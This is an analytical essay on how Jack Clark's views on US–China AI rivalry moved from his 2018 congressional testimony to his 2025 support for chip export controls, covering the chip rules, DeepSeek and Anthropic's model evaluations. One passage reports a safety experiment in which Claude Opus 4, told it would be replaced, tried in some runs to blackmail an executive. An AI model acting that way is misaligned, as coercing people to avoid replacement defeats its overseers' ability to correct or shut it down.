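# Jack Clark on the US–China AI race: from early warnings to support for chip export controls

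## What Clark said about AI competition at OpenAI, 2018–2020

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was a journalist at Bloomberg before working on policy at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020. By June 2026 he was Anthropic's head of public benefit, according to the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots. Alongside these jobs he has written *Import AI*, a newsletter in which he discusses recent AI research, explains why he thinks each item matters, and usually ends with a very short science fiction story.

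In June 2025, Clark told a US House committee that America can and must win the AI race and should tighten its limits on chip sales to China. Critics have read this as a break with what he said at OpenAI.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to named countries or require a licence for it. Here, the goods are advanced AI chips and the tools that make them. Arms-race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states, chiefly the US and China, that one side must win.

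That framing was already common during Clark's OpenAI years. In *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a Brookings Institution report, Hass and Balin described near-daily references to the Cold War under President Trump and frequent analogies to an arms race. Pascal and Hwang (2019) objected to the framing in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, arguing that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted many arms races, but argued that they would not look like a face-off between the US and China because AI is software, not hardware.

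Clark joined a CNAS task force on AI and national security. Ian Hogarth also thanked him, among others, for feedback on *AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay in which Hogarth predicted that machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. The acknowledgment doesn't show which parts of the essay Clark agreed with.

### The testimony of April 2018

On 18 April 2018 Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before the information technology subcommittee of the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. According to the biography the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) posted for the hearing, *Import AI* had more than ten thousand readers. In the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) he made three recommendations, on ethical norms, the workforce and measurement.

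Clark wanted researchers, companies and officials to develop norms for responsible AI development together. He thought regulation would be easier later if the field had already settled on conventions, which could then serve as templates for law. He pointed to research on bias as evidence that this works, saying that when researchers exposed biases in existing AI systems, the operators usually made substantive changes without hard law. This is decent evidence about companies that care what the public thinks of them, but much weaker evidence about rival governments or people who want to do harm.

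Clark's main worry about the workforce was that universities could not keep up with demand. The University of California at Berkeley admitted 13 of 474 applicants for AI doctorates in 2011 and 46 of 2,229 in 2018, so it became harder to get in even though the number of places more than tripled. Clark asked for more funded PhD fellowships, with particular attention to students from abroad, since the US should want to educate the smartest people in the world. He also asked for retraining programmes and small amounts of public money to help universities spin out companies.

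Clark's most concrete proposals were about measuring AI. He suggested that Congress empower one agency to lead this work, with the standards institute NIST as the logical candidate, and that it consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress before it closed. These proposals addressed a lack of data. There was little information about where governments and firms were using AI, and nobody outside the self-driving car companies knew how fast their systems were improving, because the companies kept the figures secret. Clark knew of such gaps from helping run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI progress.

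The passage most relevant to export controls is in the part about norms. OpenAI and other organisations had just published a report on malicious uses of AI, and Clark was explaining why. He noted that the technology that diagnoses tumours from X-rays can also help someone surveil or target individuals, and that someone could turn a cleaning robot into a device for delivering bombs. He gave four reasons why such misuse is hard to prevent by ordinary means: the capabilities are software, they spread widely, they run on standard hardware, and people all over the world develop them. As a result, he wrote, "traditional control regimes and other policy tools don't seem to apply". He proposed instead to change developers' habits, so that they think twice before releasing something that others could easily repurpose, and look at their own work as an attacker would.

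Clark's argument concerns the spread of finished, fairly cheap AI tools to malicious users. He did not discuss a rival state or chips as a point of control, and the testimony does not name China. It would therefore be wrong to cite the passage as opposition to chip export controls. But one of his four premises also applies to them. If dangerous AI runs on standard hardware that anyone can buy, then restricting special hardware won't achieve much either. Anyone who later defends chip controls has to explain why that premise fails for the most capable systems, even if it holds for deepfakes.

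Clark already had some of the material for such an explanation. The reading list for *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview with a colleague at OpenAI, credits Clark as one of six authors of *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's analysis of the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs. The testimony was mostly about running existing tools, which has very different hardware needs from training the largest models.

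In the same testimony, Clark repeatedly expressed a wish for American leadership. He introduced his recommendations as areas where success would let the US lead the development of AI and so coordinate the global response to it. He warned that without aggressive investment in basic research, the country risked squandering that lead, and with it the chance to shape national and global rules. In closing, he said that American leadership on norms, education and measurement would help the entire world.

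Clark treats leadership as a means to an end, because the leading country gets to write the rules. All of his proposals for gaining the lead, such as fellowships or technical competitions, would strengthen the country itself, and none would slow another country down. I think this is the main difference between his position and arms-race framing, which requires an opponent.

Clark attached the OpenAI Charter, published shortly before the hearing. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping another project if it shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to succeeding first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success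 within two years.

The clause is a stronger statement against racing than anything in Clark's own testimony. But it is a company's promise about other projects and doesn't mention countries, and it applies only to projects that meet OpenAI's conditions on values and safety. In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge, reasoning that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Clark held up the Charter as an example for other companies, so he clearly endorsed it, but it is OpenAI's statement rather than his own.

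### Drone swarms and the GPT-2 interview

Clark made his most direct remark about a US–China arms race the following February, on an 80,000 Hours podcast with his colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. They recorded it on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it declined to release in full for fear of misuse. Clark was by then OpenAI's policy director and spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others outside the company.

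Clark thought the AI community talked too little about militaries, and mostly in terms of what it did or didn't want them to do. He expected militaries to do something with AI eventually anyway, and thought researchers should be in a position to make it safe in a way that made sense to the militaries. He imagined the US and China building highly autonomous drone swarms in the South China Sea. If researchers had treated militaries as an adversary until then, the militaries might not listen to their ideas about safety. He said that would be "uniquely destabilizing" and maybe one of the places where arms-race dynamics could quickly take hold.

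Clark thought it was reasonable to worry that sensitive information could leak to militaries in these conversations, but he still proposed more contact with them as a remedy for the arms race. This position was unpopular among AI workers at the time. Google employees had protested against the use of the company's AI in drones, and Clark cited their protest in the interview as a sign that the field was becoming political.

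The GPT-2 decision put the testimony's advice on norms into practice. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower manufacturer that opens its publicity by announcing that the mower leaks a bit of oil, hoping for a better public discussion about leaks. Brundage, rather than Clark, mentioned managing compute as a possible policy tool.

### *Import AI* and the work of colleagues

*Import AI* should be used with some care as a source, because for a time Matthew van der Merwe wrote its policy section, with light editing by Clark. Van der Merwe wrote some of the newsletter's clearest passages on cooperation. In issue 129, from about January 2019, he reported that France and Canada planned an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

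Clark's own remarks are more scattered. In issue 110, from about September 2018, he wrote about the UN talks on autonomous weapons and how hard it is to get 125 states to agree. He described the regulatory problem much as he had to Congress, saying that the technology had spread quickly and that most of the dangerous capabilities were in software. Amandeep Gill, who chaired the talks, had told The Verge that AI was "perhaps not so different" from earlier technologies, apart from the speed and scale of change.

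A few months later, in *Import AI 128*, Clark covered a system by Chinese researchers, some of them at the facial recognition company Megvii, that works out the position of people's bodies from images. He noted that it could help with fitness games and with flagging violent behaviour in a crowd of protestors. He called AI in general "omni-use" because its benign applications are hard to separate from the others, and he did not present the work as a Chinese threat.

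In *Import AI 149*, published on 3 June 2019, Clark reported on the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical standards from a coalition of influential Chinese groups. He drew attention to their heavy emphasis on international cooperation at a time of rising tension between nations over digital technology. He led the issue with this news item, which suggests he thought it mattered, but he was describing what the Chinese groups had written.

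Clark wrote most fully about competition on 20 January 2020, in a short essay in *Import AI 181* (Clark, 2020). It described what he called "chiplomacy", in which countries compete for compute and other technological assets through diplomacy, some of it underhand. One of his examples was American pressure on the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. Another was the RISC-V foundation's decision to move from Delaware to Switzerland so that it could work more easily with people from many countries. The foundation looks after an open chip design standard.

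He compared all this with the politics of oil in the twentieth century, when states used companies to seize resources abroad and oil companies grew powerful enough to direct governments. He worried more specifically that the world's technology would split in two. China and the West already had separate software, cloud infrastructure and networks, but they still shared chips and the machinery for making them. American trade policy had encouraged China to invest in its own chip designs, though not yet in the technology to manufacture them. If China began investing in that too, Clark expected two diverging schools of chipmaking in about twenty years. He predicted that the "tech-resource wars" of this century would be worse than the resource wars of the last.

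Clark didn't say whether the pressure on ASML was wise or a mistake, though his essay could easily be read as an argument against export controls. He described a mechanism similar to one in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The paper called AI chips "not yet a promising target" for wider controls, because if the US restricted chips without first restricting the equipment that makes them, the targeted countries would build their own factories and the US would lose its advantage. In his testimony Clark had described the hardware as "standard", but by early 2020 he was writing about advanced chips as a scarce resource that states fight over.

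OpenAI's best-developed argument about racing in these years was a 2019 paper on cooperation over safety. Askell was its corresponding author, and Clark's *Import AI 155* (15 July 2019) included a summary by van der Merwe. The paper treats safety as a collective action problem in which two firms each choose whether to maintain or reduce their investment in safety. If both believe that the first to reach a breakthrough will gain a great deal, each risks losing a lot by spending time on safety while the other moves ahead. Cooperation gets easier when each firm trusts the other to cooperate, when both gain from it, and when a firm that cooperates alone doesn't lose too much. The proposed remedies included joint projects between firms, outside oversight, and correcting false beliefs about what responsible development involves.

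Clark featured the paper in his newsletter, and it fits what he had told Congress about norms. Treating it as his own position on China would be a stretch, especially because the players in its model are companies. The same caution applies to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report on how developers could let outsiders check their safety claims. Brundage was its lead author and had many co-authors, so the report is poor evidence of what any one of them thought about rivalry between states.

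On this evidence, Clark's early warnings were real but fairly mild. In his own words, he worried about a military arms race starting and about a world divided by fights over chips. He did not call on the US to stop competing or oppose chip controls, and from the beginning he wanted the US to lead. *Import AI* published roughly 150 issues in these three years, so a handful of them can't prove that he never went further. But the firmest language against racing from this period is in the OpenAI Charter, and the most careful argument for cooperation is in a paper by his colleagues.

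## How his position moved between 2021 and spring 2025

On 29 September 2022 Clark, by then at Anthropic, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about American leadership in computing. He thanked the senators for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research in the US, and called for infrastructure to test and experiment with AI systems. As in 2018, he wanted the US to get ahead by building up its own capacity. Eight days later, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips.

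### How the chip controls work

The Biden administration announced the new export controls on 7 October 2022. They applied to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so that China could neither buy the best chips nor easily produce its own. In *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen called the controls a landmark in US–China relations.

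The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing-power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The second was 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

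The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering just one. It designed the H800, an H100 with slower interconnect and nearly the same processing power for AI work, and sold it to China legally. Allen later described the H800 to Congress as a degraded H100 built to comply with the rule.

The administration tightened the controls on 17 October 2023 (Henshall, 2023, *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China*). The revision dropped the interconnect test, so processing power alone could now put a chip under control, and the H800 could no longer be sold freely. It also added a test of processing power per unit of chip area, which made it harder to get round the rule with many smaller chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, the controls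 took full effect only then. Nvidia could still sell another chip, the H20, because it has too little processing power to trigger the 2023 limits. Its high memory bandwidth makes it well suited to running models.

In 2018, Clark doubted that traditional controls could work on AI. The chip rules avoid most of the problems behind that doubt because they restrict hardware rather than software. Few companies can design or manufacture the chips, and developers need huge numbers of them only for the largest systems.

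The problems return once training is over. A finished model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chip controls can therefore delay a country's next model while doing little to stop existing models from spreading. Clark did not compare the 2022 rules with his 2018 testimony when the rules came out, so this account of how the two fit together is a reconstruction.

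Clark's immediate reaction was one short item in *Import AI 307* on 25 October (Clark, 2022). He recommended Allen's analysis and summarised the controls as a set of overlapping policies "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry". He offered that phrase as a summary of Allen's piece, although it sounds like criticism. He called the controls a huge deal and told readers to be prepared for a Chinese response. He used his old word "chiplomacy" in the heading, but didn't return to his 2020 forecast that trade pressure could split the world's chipmaking in two, or say whether the policy was a good one.

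### The UN briefing

On 18 July 2023 Clark briefed the UN Security Council on AI. The Council's official record of the meeting, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the other briefer. In his remarks, which he posted as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), Clark said that "the governments of the world must come together" and make the development of powerful AI systems a shared endeavour across society. Otherwise, he thought, a small number of competing firms would dictate how the technology developed.

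Clark asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can make and sell, that keeps getting cheaper and more capable, and that gives its sellers political influence. In a note introducing the speech, he added that solving safety but not this concentration of power might leave society too unstable for the safety work to matter much. He knew that some people in AI policy found this controversial.

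His remedy was much the same as in 2018. He argued that governments should invest in measuring what AI systems can do, because they cannot hold developers to account without standards for testing, and the companies always know more than their regulators. His encouraging examples included China's new rules on generative AI and work by the EU, NIST and the British government.

In his Security Council briefing, Clark didn't mention chip controls, which were then nine months old. This is weak evidence of what he thought about them, since China has a permanent seat on the Council and a guest briefer would be unlikely to recommend cutting off its chips there. He described a race between companies, as did his former OpenAI colleagues' work on cooperation.

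In testimony to the House Science Committee, soon after a national pilot programme for sharing AI research resources launched in early 2024, Clark still urged the US to take a leading role in steering responsible AI development. He wanted federal money to give more people access to data and compute. Within about a year, he had called for a common effort at the UN and told Congress that the US should lead, so the dates don't fit a simple switch from one position to the other.

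### China's missing compute, and DeepSeek

Clark came closest to the premise behind chip controls in November 2024. In *Import AI 391* (2024), he reviewed Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent. It outscored Meta's Llama 3.1, the previous leading open model, on a broad range of tests, though Llama stayed ahead on a couple of the hardest. Clark warned that Chinese labs had sometimes inflated their test results, but he found Tencent's paper measured and sensible.

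Clark concluded that "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters". He estimated that Tencent had used between 10^24 and 10^25 arithmetic operations to train its model, while many Western frontier models took between 10^25 and 10^26, about ten times as many. He thought the Tencent team might compete with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had equal compute.

Clark presented the gap as a fact about the industry and made no recommendation. Although he didn't say so, if he was right, limiting China's compute is close to the only way to keep its labs behind, because the US can't count on having better researchers.

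Two months later he wrote about the limits of control. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had also used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked answers and trained smaller models on them. This technique, called distillation, can cheaply copy some of one model's abilities into another. The resulting versions of Llama and of Qwen, a Chinese open model, approached OpenAI's o1-mini on a programming test and beat it on a mathematics test.

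On 27 January, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 397* that the distillation result was the most underhyped part of the R1 release. He thought it meant that anyone trying to control AI would have to control compute and electricity, and keep the best models' reasoning from leaking through the websites that serve them. Because R1 was already free to download, he considered these forms of control "moot" and said that AI capabilities worldwide had taken a "one-way ratchet forward". He also congratulated DeepSeek on its boldness.

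This is much like his argument to Congress in 2018. He did not mention export controls by name, and one can believe both that R1 would spread and that the US should restrict chips. Still, someone campaigning for chip controls would not normally present the news this way, and his chief executive presented it quite differently that same week.

### Anthropic's case for controls

Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, linked on 29 January to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei accepted that DeepSeek's engineers were very good but denied that they had overturned the economics of AI. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a cost that fitted this trend.

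Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so their total spending keeps rising. He therefore rejected the usual inference that cheaper training makes chips matter less. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he argued, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. That temporary lead might then become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

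Amodei also responded to the worry about R1, arguing that reasoning training was so new that a little money still bought large improvements, and several labs could produce such models if they had a strong one to start from. He expected this to stop once everyone was spending heavily. Clark was writing about abilities that had already spread, while Amodei was asking who would build the next generation.

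DeepSeek's hardware shows that the early rules still let many advanced chips reach China. Reports that Amodei cited, without vouching for them, put its stock at 50,000 chips, including some H100s that must have been smuggled, H800s probably shipped before the 2023 revision, and H20s that were still legal to export. Amodei took this as evidence that the government was closing loopholes, and argued that it should close the H20 one too. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion. That is plausible, but legal sales didn't have to be hidden. Anthropic later cited a figure of one million H20s shipped to China in 2024, so a ban that exempted the H20 could not have kept the total in the tens of thousands.

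Amodei had argued for stronger controls a few weeks before the essay. That January the outgoing Biden administration also issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, or the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries: close allies could buy chips almost freely, a large middle tier faced caps, and countries such as China got none. The caps were meant to leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to divert.

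Anthropic gave the Trump White House its advice on 6 March 2025. Its first recommendation was that the government build up its ability to test powerful AI, which is Clark's old theme. Then came export controls. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to:

- ban sales of the H20 to China
- require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips
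- reduce the size of order that middle-tier countries could place without review, then 1,700 H100s or about $40 million
- give the agency that enforces export rules more money

The company also warned that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage the whole system, since the thief would get a model trained on restricted chips without needing the chips. It ended its submission by hoping that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". This is much blunter than anything in Clark's 2018 testimony, which presented American leadership as a way to help the whole world.

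Anthropic went further in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April. The company called the diffusion rule essential to winning the competition with China and asked the government not to pause it, even while making changes. It also wanted middle-tier countries with good security to be able to earn a larger allowance. Anthropic adopted arms-race framing outright, writing that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

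Anthropic supported its argument by noting that the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. Its most direct evidence that controls worked came from the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates, the gap widens by a factor of about 4.6 every three years.

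But late 2021 is roughly a year before the October 2022 controls. Earlier American restrictions may account for some of the slowdown, and the later ones may have prolonged it, but the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the chip rules caused it. Liang's remark is better evidence, because he had no obvious reason to make American policy look good. The administration was not persuaded to keep the diffusion rule and scrapped it in May, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

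### What Clark has said about his own change

Neither company submission names an individual author, and Amodei's essay presents his own views. Clark was Anthropic's head of policy by June 2025, according to the *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), so he very probably contributed to the submissions, but their wording is not evidence of his personal reasoning.

On the day of the White House submission, Axios (2025) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Clark and Amodei would meet Trump administration officials and congressional Republicans the following week. They planned to press for stronger export controls and a strong stance against China. Their meetings were to include the House Select Committee, to which Clark testified that June. This places him in the campaign for controls about six weeks after he wrote that R1 made control harder.

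Clark did not say in any of the statements discussed here that he had changed his mind about racing, China or controls, or explain why. He may have done so in an interview or in another issue of the newsletter, since ninety issues separate the one on the chip controls from the one on R1. Without such an explanation, any account of his reasons is inference.

R1 can't have started Anthropic's campaign for stronger controls, because Amodei was already arguing for them before its release. A better explanation seems to be a shorter forecast for when powerful AI would arrive. In 2018 Clark recommended fellowships, norms and better measurement, all of which take years to have an effect. By March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI as early as late 2026, and in April it argued that controls would give the most leverage if the government acted immediately, while Chinese chips were still inferior.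 Someone who came to believe that forecast could move from the 2018 policies to export controls without changing his mind about what American leadership was for. Clark may have reasoned this way, but that is a guess.

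## The case Clark made to Congress in 2025, and where it stands in 2026

On 25 June 2025 Clark testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), chairman John Moolenaar opened the hearing by announcing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. Clark didn't object to this language, and he told one member that Anthropic had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". In 2018 he had wanted the US to lead, but he had not told Congress whom the US should beat.

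### The argument for controls

Put together, Clark's written testimony and his answers at the hearing amount to this argument:

1. Powerful AI, which he pictured as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.
2. AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI from an authoritarian country will be authoritarian, whatever its developers personally want.
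3. People can misuse AI, and AI can act in ways its makers didn't intend. The US can manage both risks at home but can't manage them in China.
4. The competition runs on compute, and China is years from making the best chips itself.
5. So the US should maintain and strengthen its controls on advanced chips.

When Representative Torres asked how close China was to matching TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and ASML, Clark said it was multiple years behind. Whether that lead is long enough depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. If it is eighteen months away, the controls only have to hold for a short time, but fifteen years would give China time to build its own chip industry, as Clark had feared in 2020.

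His evidence for the claim about values came from Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek models. When Anthropic asked R1 to act as an online content moderator, it consistently followed known Chinese censorship rules. It also gave harsher ratings to posts criticising human rights abuses by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the US. These results are decent evidence about censorship, but much weaker evidence about a Chinese model used to design drugs. Clark offered no similar test of his claim that AI from democracies would be better for all humanity.

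To illustrate accidents, he described an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers had it work as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark added that models from every major lab did similar things, which makes it less clear what managing the risk at home means. He explained to Representative Dunn that American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, whereas Americans wouldn't hear about it in a Chinese model. That is an argument about disclosure, and the testing agreements he described were voluntary.

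Even if Clark was right about all this, chip controls may only postpone a dangerous Chinese system. The value of the delay would then depend on how the US uses it. Clark seems to have seen this, because he called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and asked for several other things.

He wanted CAISI, the body within NIST that tests AI models, to check them for national security dangers and for behaviour like the blackmail. This repeated his 2018 proposal on measurement, which also involved NIST. He also wanted the government to use far more AI and to give every federal worker an AI assistant. Anthropic sells such assistants, and all 18 US intelligence agencies already had its Claude Gov models, so Clark had a commercial interest in this request.

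Finally, he asked for 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. According to Torres, the US had added a little over 50 gigawatts for all purposes in 2024, and China more than 400. In an interview for Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), Clark also pointed to China's many new nuclear plants and said America should build most of its data centres at home.

When Representative Moran asked for the most important thing the US was failing to do, Clark named power, then enough compute, then the government's ability to set standards and check safety. None of these would slow China down. Moran was asking about gaps, and export controls already existed, so the answer doesn't show that Clark thought controls were less important. But he still put a lot of weight on building America's own capacity, as he had at OpenAI.

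### What Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek found

Anthropic had tested both the original R1 from January 2025 and R1-0528, an update from late May. It judged that each model, when released, was about six months behind the US frontier on some of the tests Anthropic uses to look for dangerous abilities in its own models.

In one task, a model had to write code to speed up the training of another model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 achieved a median speedup of 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for the original R1. Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, reached 26.25%, Claude Opus 4 reached 200%, and an experienced human engineer reached 400%. On tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the update raised DeepSeek's score from about 17 to 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80.

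DeepSeek did better at hacking. Anthropic set ten difficult challenges in which a model had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. R1-0528 solved them about 20% less often than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 3.6 beat it on only six of the ten. On the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, R1 beat the newest Claude models. The gap therefore varied widely by task, and "six months behind" is only a rough summary of it.

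Anthropic also gave the models 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists had rated as concerning. DeepSeek's R1-0528 refused only 4 of them. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, which means they still answered about half. Representative Stevens later described Claude as consistently refusing such requests, and Clark repeated the figures in his reply without pointing out that they don't support her description.

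These tests covered only DeepSeek, so they don't show how good Alibaba's or Tencent's models were, or what the Chinese government had in private. Anthropic, which chose the tests, also competes with DeepSeek. Clark argued sensibly that such tests should stay confidential so that developers can't prepare for them, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from repeating them.

More importantly for export controls, the tests measure the gap but don't show what caused it. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee that September, Clark (2025) said that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. If so, China gained a year while the chip rules were in force, although DeepSeek reported using chips it had probably bought before the government closed the first big loophole in the rules. The word "temporarily" is hard to reconcile with Clark's own numbers,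 since R1-0528 was about six months behind too. His better evidence that the change was temporary was that DeepSeek hadn't released another major model since. He conceded that neither version of R1 had abilities that would create materially new national security risks.

### Safety, the Manhattan Project and mandatory testing

Representative Johnson objected that safety and speed conflict, so America might lose the race by getting safety right. Clark replied that people buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, so manufacturers compete on safety and the market grows. He expected the same of AI and said, "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here."

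The analogy works for reliability, which customers want and will pay for. It works less well for bioweapons or runaway systems, because an airbag benefits the driver, while a model that refuses to help a terrorist mostly benefits people who never bought it. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst testifying beside Clark, answered that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

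Torres called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the US effort to build the first atomic bomb, and asked whether the comparison was false. Clark thought it partly was, because private companies rather than the government had created frontier AI and were still building it. But he thought the project had been right to keep its core resources in the US. He wanted energy and compute to be there too, so that developers could build the most powerful systems under full American security protection. He did not challenge Torres's description of a "strategic arms race" for superintelligence.

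Representative Khanna then asked whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark said the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving as quickly as possible, which is close to the trade-off he had just told Johnson he didn't see. He answered that it was "too early". He said government and industry first had to agree on good tests, ideally within a year and before powerful AI arrived, and could then decide whether voluntary testing was enough. But he wanted a federal framework for regulating AI more broadly soon, and thought the states should keep the option of acting until there was one.

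Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and the third witness, said that if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, the US should consider a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risks. Clark's testimony made no such suggestion, and he first discussed international agreements in his written answers.

### The H20 and the "bargaining position"

Clark sent those answers on 10 September 2025. The Trump administration had blocked exports of the H20, the Nvidia chip designed for China, in April, but decided in July to allow them.

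Clark said he was very concerned because China can't otherwise legally buy memory as fast as the H20's. A model reads its weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. Clark cited an estimate from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the H20 runs models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20% faster than the H100, which the US had banned. He added that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

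That is a strong case that the 2023 limits, which were based on processing power, used the wrong measure, at least for running models. Clark also called the H20 the "crucial missing link" that would let Chinese developers train and deploy the best models in weeks rather than years. His figures don't support this, because they describe running models rather than training them, and DeepSeek had already trained a model six months behind the frontier. His other evidence was a press report that trouble with Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, which fits his argument but is only one delay at one company.

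Representative Moulton asked how the US could reach an agreement like the Geneva Conventions for military AI, one that might restrain America's adversaries. Clark's first recommendation was stronger export controls, which he wrote would preserve America's technological advantage and its "bargaining position in establishing international norms".

He didn't explain how this would work, but the reasoning is probably that a country has little reason to accept limits if it expects to overtake its rival. If it is short of chips and likely to stay behind, it loses less by agreeing to limits and may gain something in return. The country in front would also have more say over the terms. Controls would probably also make compliance easier to check, because an agency that can trace advanced chips has some idea of who could be training a large model. Clark hinted at this when he wrote that the Bureau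 of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, needed enough money "to verify future agreements".

On this reading, the controls are meant to help reach an agreement. This fits the purpose he gave American leadership in 2018, though he now wanted to gain part of the lead by holding another country back.

But the US can only bargain with the controls if it might relax them, and Clark never said what China would get in return for accepting limits. In June he had told the committee that cutting off China's access to chips was important for an "enduring advantage". If the US intends to keep its lead indefinitely, China has little reason to agree to a deal. China might also refuse any deal that confirmed it in second place and build its own chips instead. Clark didn't say outright that China would be a party to the agreements either, although that was the point of Moulton's question.

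### Chip sales since the hearing

The US government has mostly moved away from what Clark asked for. In December 2025 it approved exports of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, while keeping Nvidia's Blackwell generation off limits. Feith (2026), a former Trump official who favours strict controls, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that the Commerce Department had attached fairly restrictive licensing rules and that by April 2026 China hadn't received a single H200. Feith thought the Chinese government might be partly responsible, because some officials wanted to force the country's labs to use Huawei chips. If so, Beijing is itself pushing towards the divided chip industry that Clark predicted in 2020.

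Smugglers still brought many banned chips into China. Feith cited an estimate of the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. That many would be worth very roughly $15 billion at the price implied by Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House. Amodei had written in January 2025 that even $10 billion worth would be hard to hide, so smuggling has probably gone further than he expected.

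Chinese companies also had legal ways round the rules. They could rent time on American chips in foreign data centres, because the controls apply to the physical chip. And when the administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it apparently also dropped an older restriction, absorbed into that rule, on sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. For about a year, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy Blackwells that its parent could not. The Commerce Department announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

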